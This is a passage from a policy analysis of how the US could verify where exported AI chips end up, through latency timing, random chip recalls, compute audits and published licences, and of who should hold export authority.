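| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Forged papers |
| Visiting the data centre | Location | High | Dummy servers |
| Fixed remote cameras | Location | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Recalling random chips | Location | High | Replicas with copied serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | High | Manipulated network routes |
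| Deeper checks on buyers | User | Medium | Hidden owners missing from databases |
| Auditing exporters' checks on buyers | User | Medium | Customers the exporter never reports |
| Comparing stated use with the buyer's business | Use | Low | A front company with a plausible business |
| Auditing rented compute | Use | Medium | Renting from several providers |

A trusted server can set a limit on how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from the Malaysian state of Johor, and a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Johor in 2 milliseconds is therefore not in China.

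A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. If officials allow for those delays, a smuggler can use an unusually fast private line to make a distant chip look closer. Someone who takes over one of the trusted servers can falsify the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating therefore looks generous, especially if the adversary is a government. A dense network of servers near risky locations would help, because officials could then require very fast replies.

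The method is cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald citing estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. That is at most about what Nvidia currently takes in every 15 minutes. But the method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it would not detect a chip diverted from a warehouse until someone noticed that the chip had never reported.

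Officials could detect diverted chips without visiting a data centre by recalling chips at random. They would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an operator had diverted 10 percent of its chips, a random request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

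Checking what customers do with rented chips is harder. An auditor can estimate a customer's total computing from the provider's records:

total operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × time × number of chips

Under the November rule, a provider can rent at most 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. Running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would perform about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the training threshold in California's law. The total number of operations would help reveal a large training run, but would not show whether a smaller model was for medicine or weapons. A customer could also divide its work among providers, so they would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

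None of these checks would find chips already smuggled into China that never connect to an outside network. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, notes that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, so a country can hide a lot of computing by spreading it over many small sites.

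The administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, almost twice what Congress provided for 2026. Avellar and Grunewald still expect BIS to remain short of resources, and they favour having accredited private auditors do the checking, though no such system exists yet. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors itself and recalling some of the chips they have approved.

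According to Faisal, Nvidia announced in late November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This policy makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that foreign customers will not tolerate tracking. But Nvidia can change its own policy when a customer objects, which it could not do with a legal requirement.

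### Moving export authority, or publishing licences

Some lawmakers have suggested taking export authority away from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or withholding money from his department, according to Mollman. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat in line to take over in January as chair of the subcommittee that funds Commerce, said he was prepared to withhold money. Cutting BIS's funding would leave it with fewer inspectors, so Congress would need to confine any cut to other parts of the department.

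Each department that could take over export licensing has conflicts of its own. The Treasury directed the November rule on remote access, but its secretary also negotiates with China. The State Department would be tempted to trade licences for diplomatic concessions, and the Defense Department has little reason to consider the downside of refusing a harmless sale. An independent agency would avoid some of these pressures, but it would take years to build and would probably employ many of the same staff, as the NRC did.

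Congress could reduce Commerce's control over the process without moving the staff. Only Commerce can now start the 30-day clock for a vote on the committee that adds companies to the Entity List, and Congress could let any department on the committee do so. This change would address the Treasury's complaint about Commerce at very little cost, although a president could still tell every department how to vote. Mast's amendment did something similar for chip limits by requiring a majority of the departments on the Operating Committee to approve changes.

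Publishing licences would help outsiders judge how BIS uses its power. The Commerce Secretary can already release them but does not have to. Congress could order BIS to publish each approved chip licence after, say, 90 days, with the buyer, model and quantity but not the price. Competitors would learn something about Nvidia's customers, but the harm would probably be small, since a House committee has already released records showing who received approval for H200s. BIS could also publish how many applications it refused and how often it overrode another department's objection. Those figures would show whether it treats Nvidia's applications differently from other companies', without revealing which suspected smugglers it is investigating.
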